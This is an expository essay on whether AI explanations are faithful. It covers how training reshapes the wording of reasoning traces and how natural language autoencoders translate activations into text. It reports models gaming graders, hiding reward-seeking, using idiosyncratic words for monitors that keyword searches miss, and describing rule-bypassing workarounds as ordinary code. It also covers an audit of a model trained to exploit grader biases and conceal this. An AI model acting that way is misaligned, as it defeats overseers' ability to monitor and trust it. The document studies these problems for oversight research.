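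The best off-the-shelf judge scored about a ninth of the ceiling on problem sets like those used for training, and about a sixth on a new one. Judges trained for the task did better. They scored 0.18 to 0.32 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a correct one. Part of this gap may exist because wrong answers often appear suddenly at the end of a trace, so a judge can do fairly well by flagging the step that gives the answer. Larger trained judges were hardly better than small ones, which suggests that much of the missing information isn't in the text.

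In another of their experiments, on moral judgement, a small model read 100 stories in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one step that made a substantial difference to the verdict. When the prompt included a hint that the narrator was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. The traces written with the hint still read like deliberation, even though most contained no such step.

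A step can be necessary and still have an advantage of zero. Suppose a model evaluating a logical expression always works out one part of it correctly. The final answer may depend on that part, but the step will score zero because the model would have written an equivalent step in any continuation. Advantage is useful for finding where a trace could have gone differently, but it doesn't give a full account of the reasoning.

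### Polish and belief

Wording can also affect how much people believe an explanation. If the bank replaced "postcode" with "geospatial risk indicator", the explanation would contain no more information about the model, but some applicants might find it more authoritative.

LLM judges also tend to favour longer explanations, so *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) adjusted for length when testing a method that combines several reasoning traces into one graph. At equal length, the judge preferred the combined explanation 61% of the time, and 69% of the time on a set of medical questions.

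Wording may also affect human ratings. Good wording may have made weak explanations more believable in the rumour study and in Chen and colleagues' plausibility ratings, described earlier, but neither study changed the wording alone. ChatGPT's explanations of the rumours may also have given different evidence from the experts'.

A more direct test could be based on the loan table. Four groups would each read one explanation, say how strongly they believed it, and then predict the model's decisions on new applications. Comparing belief in the fluent and awkward false explanations would measure how fluency affects belief in a false claim, and comparing the two true explanations would measure the same effect for a true claim. If fluency raised belief equally in both cases, readers would become more confident without getting better at telling true explanations from false ones.

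### Where form carries information

Even the loan table doesn't separate form and content perfectly. The awkward true explanation includes "Swap debt: still decline", which shows the applicant that paying off her debts wouldn't change the decision. The fluent one says that the postcode caused the decision and that another address would have changed it, but it doesn't say what would happen if she reduced her debts, so she might still try paying them off.

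Shortening an explanation often causes differences like this, because what seems like padding may be a condition or an exception. "The model declines applications from this postcode" is shorter than "The model declines applications from this postcode unless the applicant already has an account", but it is wrong for applicants who have one. A paraphrase of the same length is safer, but it can still turn "usually" into "always".

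Order can matter too. Take a list of two rules that the bank's computer applies from the top, stopping at the first one that fits:

1. If the postcode is on the list, decline.
2. If the income is above £60,000, approve.

Swapping the order of the rules would change the decision for every high earner in a listed postcode. In a paragraph that only mentions income and postcode as factors, swapping their order would not change the stated facts, but many readers would assume the first factor matters more. If the model gives more weight to the second, the explanation will mislead those readers even though every sentence in it is true.

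Notation also affects what a reader can do with an explanation. "Higher debts reduce the score" and "score = 700 − 2 × debt" describe the same relationship, but only the formula lets a reader calculate a new applicant's score. Turning the sentence into a formula would require adding the numbers, which would probably be lost if the formula were put into ordinary words. In Wang and Reid's study, the graphs recorded calculations but not phrases that announce a goal or link one step to the next. Such phrases may partly explain why some rewrites helped more than others that contained the same calculations.

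Researchers can still separate form from content well enough for many purposes if they measure content by what readers conclude. They could give people two versions of an explanation, with plenty of time and any definitions they need, and ask them to predict the model's decisions. If careful readers of both versions make the same predictions, the versions have the same content for that task. The researchers could then set a time limit and compare speed and mistakes, and any difference would come from the form. If the careful readers disagree, as they would about whether the loan applicant should pay off her debts, the rewrite changed the content, and its score isn't a reliable measure of the wording.

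## How training changes the wording of reasoning traces

The paraphrasing experiments suggest that a model can often reach the same answer from differently worded traces. If so, rewarding correct answers does little to preserve wording that people find easy to read. Traces start out in human language because the model was first trained on human writing. Later training can move the wording away from ordinary prose or back towards it.

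### Why traces start out in human language

Before a language model learns to reason at length, it is pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for both R1-Zero and R1, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the collection included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. So the model could imitate many kinds of worked solution, from textbook proofs to rough notes, before any reinforcement learning.

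Reinforcement learning can only reward text that the model actually produces, so it begins with these styles and makes some of them more common. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 outputs. The training algorithm compared the reward for each output, r<sub>i</sub>, with the rewards for the whole group:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive A<sub>i</sub> makes the tokens in that output more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If four of the 16 outputs are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0, each correct output has an A<sub>i</sub> of 1.73 and each incorrect one has an A<sub>i</sub> of −0.58.

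This number applies to the whole output. If a correct trace contains an odd word that didn't contribute to the answer, training makes that word slightly more likely along with the useful steps. These effects may cancel out over many questions, but that isn't guaranteed. The algorithm also includes a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. The penalty only weakly keeps the model's wording close to human text, because DeepSeek replaced the copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run.

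OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes three ways reinforcement learning could make traces less informative. Length limits reward a model for writing less. Indirect pressure arises if a model gets more reward by avoiding lines of reasoning that tend to end in low rewards, even though nobody grades the reasoning. Noise in the training updates could also make traces drift at random. But in two of its large training runs, OpenAI found that a second model, the monitor, could still infer the first model's behaviour from its traces about as well as before, and better in the early steps. These results don't rule out a decline in longer runs. They also measure only how well the monitor can infer behaviour, so odd wording would lower the score only if it made that harder.

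### R1-Zero, R1 and the cost of consistent language

DeepSeek's models are the best-documented case because the company described both the training that produced hard-to-read traces and the steps it took to fix them. R1-Zero was trained with a reward that ignored the reasoning itself. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it suddenly began writing "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. The traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

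DeepSeek suggests that the language mixing came from pretraining on mostly Chinese and English text. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) supports this explanation. It applied the same training algorithm to questions in several languages and found that the reasoning gradually reverted to the language that dominated pretraining. Accuracy fell severely in languages with little training text. In this case, the traces moved towards a human language, but not necessarily one that the user could read.

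To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and added several stages:

1. It collected R1-Zero traces that had correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The base model then learned from these few thousand examples.
2. It ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language.
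3. It trained the model on about 800,000 further examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning traces from the previous stage, after DeepSeek had removed those with wrong answers, mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, with the language reward and with extra rewards for being helpful and harmless.

The language-consistency reward is a simple fraction:

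R<sub>language</sub> = words in the target language / all words in the trace

DeepSeek added a reward for the share of a trace's words that are in the language of the question. If a trace for an English question has 1,000 words and 50 are Chinese, it earns 0.95. This is added to the reward for the answer, which for a maths problem is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The Chinese words would therefore increase the expected total reward only if they raised the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. Training compares the rewards of 16 answers to the same question. When all 16 are correct, their rewards may differ only because of language, and the comparison then favours the most consistent traces.

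DeepSeek tested this reward by training with and without it. The reward slightly reduced performance on coding, and DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer traces in one language. The test doesn't show that full legibility would have as small an effect, because the reward checks only which language each word belongs to. A string of unrelated English words would get the full reward, and so would a trace that used "scoreboard" to mean something no reader would guess.

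Comparing scores from successive stages gives a rougher estimate of how the other changes affected performance. The scores below are percentages. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Test | R1-Zero | After rewritten traces | After first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
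| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The second column shows a large drop in reasoning performance for the version trained to write readable traces, but that version had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. The final R1 is a better comparison with R1-Zero. It still scored lower on CNMO and GPQA Diamond, but did better at coding and much better at following instructions. Too much else changed between the two models to tell how much of the difference came from wording. DeepSeek left open the possibility that R1-Zero's raw traces had potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors".

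DeepSeek deliberately gave R1 much of its human manner. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek thought users would find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging, so R1 writes "I" more often. The company acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says the style mainly reflects its engineering rather than human-like intelligence.

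### New vocabulary in o3

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, developed stranger wording, using words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" in its traces where they make little sense. On some difficult science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined successive versions of the model as it was trained to solve problems, before any safety training. Over this stage, the model reasoned more and more about how somebody might grade or monitor its work. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which it used for these graders and monitors, were rare at first but became more common. A larger share of their uses also came to refer to something outside the task the model had been given.

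These ordinary words are in some ways a bigger problem than "disclaim". Comparing traces with web text easily reveals a word that is thousands of times more frequent in the traces, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed that "scoreboard" had acquired a new use only after extensive manual reading. The model also used "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or AI safety. Across five tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". A monitor that searched traces for "grader" or "test" could miss a passage about watchers and scoreboards.

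The researchers chose the five tests for technical convenience. The counts also don't fully separate a change of meaning from a change of subject. If a model writes about graders more often, more of its uses of "watchers" will refer to graders, even if the meaning of the word hasn't changed. But a change of subject wouldn't explain why the model ended up using "scoreboard" and "aggregator" when plainer words were available.

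Some of the nonsense words were present before safety training. One trace from late in the earlier problem-solving stage includes "They can inspect vantage of conversation", which seems to mean that somebody can read the conversation. Researchers who have compared the two stages attribute the long runs of repeated words, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", mainly to safety training. That training used example traces, so it acted directly on the wording, and it seems to have made the traces worse.

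Some nonsense in reasoning traces may also simply be the model breaking down. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 can produce nonsensical text when its context or its own reasoning becomes too long. Such text is unlikely to have a hidden meaning.

### Language mixing in later models

Language mixing returned in a later OpenAI model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, includes measurements by Apollo Research of how many reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script:

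| Model | Non-Latin tokens | Per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 1.6 |
| A version of GPT-5.2 | 0.012% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 55 |

That is a large relative increase, but about 99.5% of the tokens were still in Latin script. The foreign words often made sense in context, but they were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops. Both explanations so far may therefore apply, since some of the words worked as substitutes and others accompanied a breakdown. The measure would also miss a switch from English to Spanish, which uses the same script.

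### Human shorthand or drift?

Some researchers think that unusual traces mostly imitate the way people write quick notes. Others think that rewarding a model only for outcomes will gradually change what its words mean, unless developers act to prevent it.

The best evidence for imitation comes from DeepSeek V3.2, a later model whose training penalised long traces and mixed languages. In one analysis, the model worked on puzzles about the order of several events, each named after an animal. It began in fairly complete sentences, but as the trace went on it dropped verbs such as "is", left out spaces after commas, and shortened the animals' names ("Dg" for "Dog", for instance). The model seemed to be developing a compressed language in response to the length penalty.

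The penalty counts tokens, however, and the abbreviations often used more of them. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two. "Cat" and "Ct" are both one. A passage from the trace took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the names spelled out. Abbreviating saves effort when writing by hand, so the habit makes sense as a copy of human notes, but it is a poor way to reduce the token penalty.

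One open model's occasional Chinese contains a similar clue. The model wrote 也不知到, which is meaningless, where 也不知道 ("also don't know") would fit. The last characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced dào, so people who type Chinese phonetically can easily pick the wrong one. The model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from text that people typed in a hurry.

These clues are good evidence of where the wording came from, but weaker evidence of how training affected it. The token count covers only one passage, and leaving out "is" does save tokens, so a length penalty could have made the whole note-taking style more common, including abbreviations that don't save any. A typing error in one model also doesn't explain why "scoreboard" came to mean a grader in another.

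The strongest evidence for drift comes from o3, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya could follow its vocabulary through training and saw it change before any safety training. R1-Zero's reasoning also became hard to read under a reward that ignored readability, and DeepSeek had to intervene several times to correct this. In the prover-verifier experiments, training only for correct answers made solutions harder for people to check. People who argue that drift occurs expect something like private notes, written in real words that make sense only to the writer, rather than an entirely new language. They point out that human languages also change when groups of speakers lose contact.

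Their opponents reply that nearly all the strangest examples come from OpenAI. Models from Google, Alibaba, Moonshot and other developers write much more ordinary traces, although some are more capable than o3, and the rerun of Jose's study removed much of the evidence against R1. The opponents suspect a fault in o3's training, since repeating a word wastes tokens and developers have a strong reason to prevent it. OpenAI may also have trained its later models on o3's traces. Those models would then have inherited their odd words, and counting each model as a new case would exaggerate the evidence for drift.

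Legible traces from other companies' models don't show whether the drift hypothesis is true either, because those companies may have trained their models to write clearly. Anthropic, for example, directly rewarded the content of traces in some earlier Claude models and trained later ones on the earlier models' traces. This objection is fair, but if odd traces count as drift and clear ones count as drift that developers corrected, no finished model could be evidence against the hypothesis.

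The two sides also disagree about what would be surprising, though both accept that models can pick up new jargon. A familiar word with an unfamiliar meaning can mislead a reader of the trace as much as an invented word can, so the practical question is how often such words appear and what causes them.

### An experiment that could decide

To find out how training changes the wording of reasoning traces, researchers would need to control the training themselves. They could train many copies of one open base model on the same problems. They would reward one group only for correct answers, add a length penalty for a second, and add a language-consistency reward for a third. They would need to repeat the training several times for each group with different random choices, and avoid training any copy on another reasoning model's traces.

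The two hypotheses predict different results for the first two groups. If models mostly imitate human shorthand, separate runs should arrive at similar abbreviations, and the original base model should predict the late traces fairly well after seeing examples of people's notes. If meanings drift, the runs should diverge. "Scoreboard" might mean a grader in one run and a list of partial results in another, so a glossary based on the first run would mislead readers of the second.

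Researchers could test such a glossary by replacing the suspect word with its supposed meaning and letting the model continue. If "grader" is a good translation of "scoreboard", the model should reach the same answers about as often as before. They could also swap in a random word of similar frequency, and if that made no difference either, the original word was probably filler. Both hypotheses might be partly right, for instance if length penalties favour human shorthand while long training without them changes what words mean.

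### Shorter traces in GPT-6 Astra

Evidence from a more recent model points to a different change, in the length of traces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) found that monitors could learn less from Astra's traces than from those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter traces and more often left them empty or nearly empty. When the researchers compared longer traces of equal length, much of the gap disappeared.

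Wording played a smaller part. Some coding tasks could not be solved honestly, and both models sometimes got around the rules. Sol's traces tended to describe these workarounds openly as bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra's often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI calls Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous and less legible, but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate concealment. Every word in such a trace may be ordinary English with its usual meaning, so neither a language-consistency reward nor a search for rare words would detect the problem.

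Astra can also change the style of its traces on request. OpenAI tests this with instructions such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from earlier in 2026, none of 13 models complied more than 15.4% of the time, and one small open model's rate fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Astra's rate rose during reinforcement learning. Forkast, a news site, reports compliance rates of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can write its trace in any requested style may be able to sound human without needing that wording to solve the problem, so a readable trace is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

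OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them, and says the change goes together with Astra's greater ability to work without writing anything down. That ability makes a full trace less necessary. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate that Astra, without a trace, could complete about half of the tasks that take a person somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes.

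When Astra does write notes, they can be very compact. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes its performance on unfamiliar games in which it could save notes for later turns. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for mechanisms of particular colours. A reader who knows the game can follow this, and it resembles human shorthand more than o3's "illusions" do. But these are notes Astra chose to keep, and ARC Prize could not see the reasoning behind them.

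### What outsiders cannot check

The same limitation affects most evidence about OpenAI's models. The company publishes excerpts and summary statistics, but outsiders can't take a random sample of raw traces and count the odd words themselves. Even selected evaluators have limited access. Apollo Research could read Astra's traces for two days. On one measure, it had to compare them with GPT-5.5's traces because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

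OpenAI has also not published the size of its length penalties or a full account of which older traces its newer models learned from, though it has committed not to optimise the traces of its frontier models directly. Astra's basic design is uncertain too. Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before writing the next token, and attributes Astra's less legible traces to this design. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, treats the design as a rumour and questions whether it has anything to do with hidden reasoning. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its traces.

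To study how wording changes during training, outsiders would need random samples of traces from successive stages and a record of what the developer rewarded at each stage. DeepSeek has published much of the reward record for R1. Schoen and Nitishinskaya have published counts and selected examples from traces at successive stages of o3's training.

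## Translating activations into text

A reasoning trace contains only what a model writes down, and some recent models, such as GPT-6 Astra, write down less than their predecessors. Lindsey (2026) similarly reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reasoning that a model doesn't write down exists only in its activations, so researchers have looked for ways to read those directly.

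A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the method, and Slava Chalnev independently arrived at a very similar design. Nobody knows the correct translation of an activation, so there are no correct examples to train on. Instead, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and the text counts as good if the result is close to the original.

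### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, the target.

1. The target reads some text. Researchers record one activation, h, at one position and one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to a length of 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and h goes in its place. The verbalizer then writes a description, z, of up to about 500 tokens.
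3. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and produces a list of numbers, R(z). It is a shortened copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from.
4. The training algorithm compares R(z) with h.

The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the two:

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

‖h − R(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the lists h and R(z). E means the average over many activations and descriptions.

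A loss is hard to interpret without knowing how much activations differ from each other in the first place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

The made-up example below compares an activation from a poem with one from a loan application, each containing two numbers. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

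| Text | Activation h | Reconstruction R(z) | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Loan application | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average | (0.7, 0.1) | – | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.17/0.50, or 0.66. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced (0.7, 0.1) would get 0, and a perfect one would get 1.

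The two models learn in different ways. The reconstructor learns from direct corrections, since the algorithm knows the right numbers and can adjust its weights to bring R(z) closer to them. The verbalizer can't learn like this because its output is made of separate words, and no small adjustment moves a word slightly closer to the right one. Instead it learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

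r = −‖h − R(z)‖²

For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the rewards of several descriptions of the same activation, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's answers to the same question. In practice, the reward uses the logarithm of the error. Both models learn from the same descriptions at the same time.

### What keeps the text readable

L does not require the text to be readable English, or even to relate to the activation's meaning. A string of nonsense would get the full reward if the reconstructor had learned to decode it. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

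The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as language models, so they can already read and write ordinary prose. But a language model has never been given one of its own middle-layer activations in place of a word, and at first it outputs nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting what comes next. One text, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, broke off in the middle of the word "Joseon". Claude's list included the formal style of a historical chronicle, the move to the next day's events and the need to finish the dynasty's name. The verbalizer then learned to write such a list from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This usually gave a fraction of variance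 explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

During reinforcement learning, a penalty also discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the way it wrote after the warm start.

Imitation therefore plays a smaller part here than in training on human rationales, but it still plays one. The verbalizer starts by copying Claude's guesses about what another model might be thinking, and Claude learned to write from people. After the rest of its training, the verbalizer still used Claude's format of short paragraphs with bold headings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt steers Claude toward certain answers and introduces unknown biases. For the warm start, they used mostly ordinary text rather than conversations with an assistant, to give Claude less room to project ideas about how assistants think.

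*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent study of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, tested what survives reinforcement learning by altering the warm start. In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add the sentence, but dropped it within the first 100 of 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries so that it would be harder to remove. After 100 rounds, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and by the end only 2 out of 1,000 did. The descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words that didn't help the reconstructor left less room for other words.

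### Evidence that the text carries information

The warm start gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. The increase was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further improvement took many more steps than the last. During this training, NLAs for three Claude models also improved on five tests with known answers, such as identifying a user's occupation when the context gives it away. Some of these gains were small; the score for Claude Opus 4.6 on a classification test, for example, rose from 83% to 86%. The tests show that the descriptions became more informative, but not that an NLA is the best way to get the information, since a language model reading the original text would probably do well on all five.

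Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions, much as Lanham and colleagues did with reasoning traces. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. So the reconstructor was not relying much on punctuation or particular word choices. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE a lot, but that also removes information. Writing quality fell steadily during training, as one would expect when nothing rewards good writing.

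A stronger test is to edit a description and see whether the target's behaviour changes to match. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave a direction:

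Δ = R(z<sub>edited</sub>) − R(z<sub>original</sub>)

They then pushed the target's own activation in that direction at that one position:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had found the planning.

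The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push might simply have made that word more likely, whatever the model was planning. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than after a push in a random direction. The edit named no particular answer, so this is better evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. But small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour in this setting, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

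NLAs have also suggested explanations that other methods then confirmed. In one case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on its own result. An attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced an output, showed the same thing. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if it had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. Researchers later found training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language.

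### Signs of unspoken suspicion

Anthropic uses NLAs to look for signs that Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. It found such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

Nobody can check directly whether Claude suspected it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measured rate of suspicion changed as expected under different conditions. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to seem more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though some of the differences could be chance. The rate also rose when they pushed the model's activations towards the idea of a test, and fell when they pushed them away from it. The percentages mean little on their own, because the researchers sampled 50 positions in each transcript and counted the transcript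 if the description of any one position showed suspicion. In a simulated blackmail test, this method found suspicion less often than Claude's written reasoning expressed it, apparently because the 50 positions tended to miss the short passage where Claude said so.

### Finding a hidden motive

The most demanding test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that automatic graders of AI answers supposedly share, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The auditor, a Claude model working as an agent, could talk to this model and use various tools. The auditor had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited mistakes in grading, so finding the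 chocolate habit alone did not count as success.

Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even when they had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a weighted sum of learned features. The sparse autoencoder had features for separate habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA's descriptions sometimes referred to a habit as a known bias of graders or mentioned the Oxford study by name.

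A win rate of 15% is still low. When auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, they found the invented study almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits auditors found.

The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained traces of the Oxford study, and it might have described the study from those traces rather than from the activation. But NLAs at a later layer did not mention biased graders, though they often mentioned particular habits, so the description must have depended at least partly on the activation.

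*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of whether an NLA built for one model also works on versions of that model with further training, including some that had learned to keep a word secret. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping model and gave the difference to the verbalizer. For most of the secret-keeping models, the description revealed the word. Because the NLA was built for the original model, its weights don't contain the secret, so it must get the word from the activations.

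### What reconstruction can't certify

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the target has just read. For the passage on the Korean court, a description might be right that the text concerns Joseon historical records but wrong that it mentions a particular king. For Opus 4.6, 64% of statements about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of those about people, places or works and 24% of those about details such as quotations. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout reinforcement learning.

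In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers tried to train an NLA to produce false statements. They asked Claude to write a warm start in which every statement was untrue, then compared the resulting NLA with an ordinary one.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
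| Deliberate falsehoods | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two scored almost the same on reconstruction, although one made about eleven times as many true claims. Training also made the ordinary NLA less truthful. A high FVE is therefore poor evidence that any particular sentence is true.

The explanation may be simple. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the reconstructor relies heavily on that word. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph, which describes the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The study used a small, rather old model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, and its best NLA was much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE (0.61), so the comparison also gives no reason to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

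Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a public NLA for the same Qwen model by changing one specific claim at a time in its output to a false alternative and measuring whether reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim made a detectable difference for only 1.6% to 4.2% of the 1,517 specific claims, depending on the threshold. That range is a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic present in the activation only 28% of the time. Much of the detail also seemed to be missing from the activation itself, which would mean that the verbalizer added it. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the score came from the general subject.

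Dingeto found another problem in small artificial models that read stories made from templates, where he knew every fact. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. For example, if the verbalizer writes "silver" whenever a story mentions a gold coin, the reconstructor can learn that "silver" means gold, and the score will be high even though the statement is always false. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not learned alongside the verbalizer, most of the coded claims no longer helped it, while the true ones still did. Nobody has shown that the NLAs for Claude contain such codes, but the rewording tests might well miss them, since a French translation of "silver" would still be false.

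Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to pick out an activation, and that a text can do this while misdescribing the activation. Similarly, a parcel addressed to "the house with the blue door" will reach the right house even if the door is green, provided that the sender and the courier both call it blue.

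Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that their training doesn't reward fidelity, and they offer some rules of thumb. Deleting a true claim from a description tends to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too unreliable to settle individual cases. Claims that recur at several neighbouring positions are more likely to be true. They advise reading descriptions for their themes, checking factual claims against the original text, and confirming anything important by another method. The advice is sensible, but they could only work out the rules from claims about the text. An auditor wants to know about the model's thinking, and the original text can't settle whether claims about that are true.

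### What the verbalizer may add or leave out

The verbalizer is a language model, so it can draw its own conclusions. Suppose the bank's loan model is also a language model, and one of its activations represents only the applicant's postcode. A verbalizer that has learned a lot about lending might write "the model is worried about her debts" because lenders usually worry about debt. This would be another fluent but false explanation, and it would seem more authoritative because it appeared to be read directly from the model's activations.

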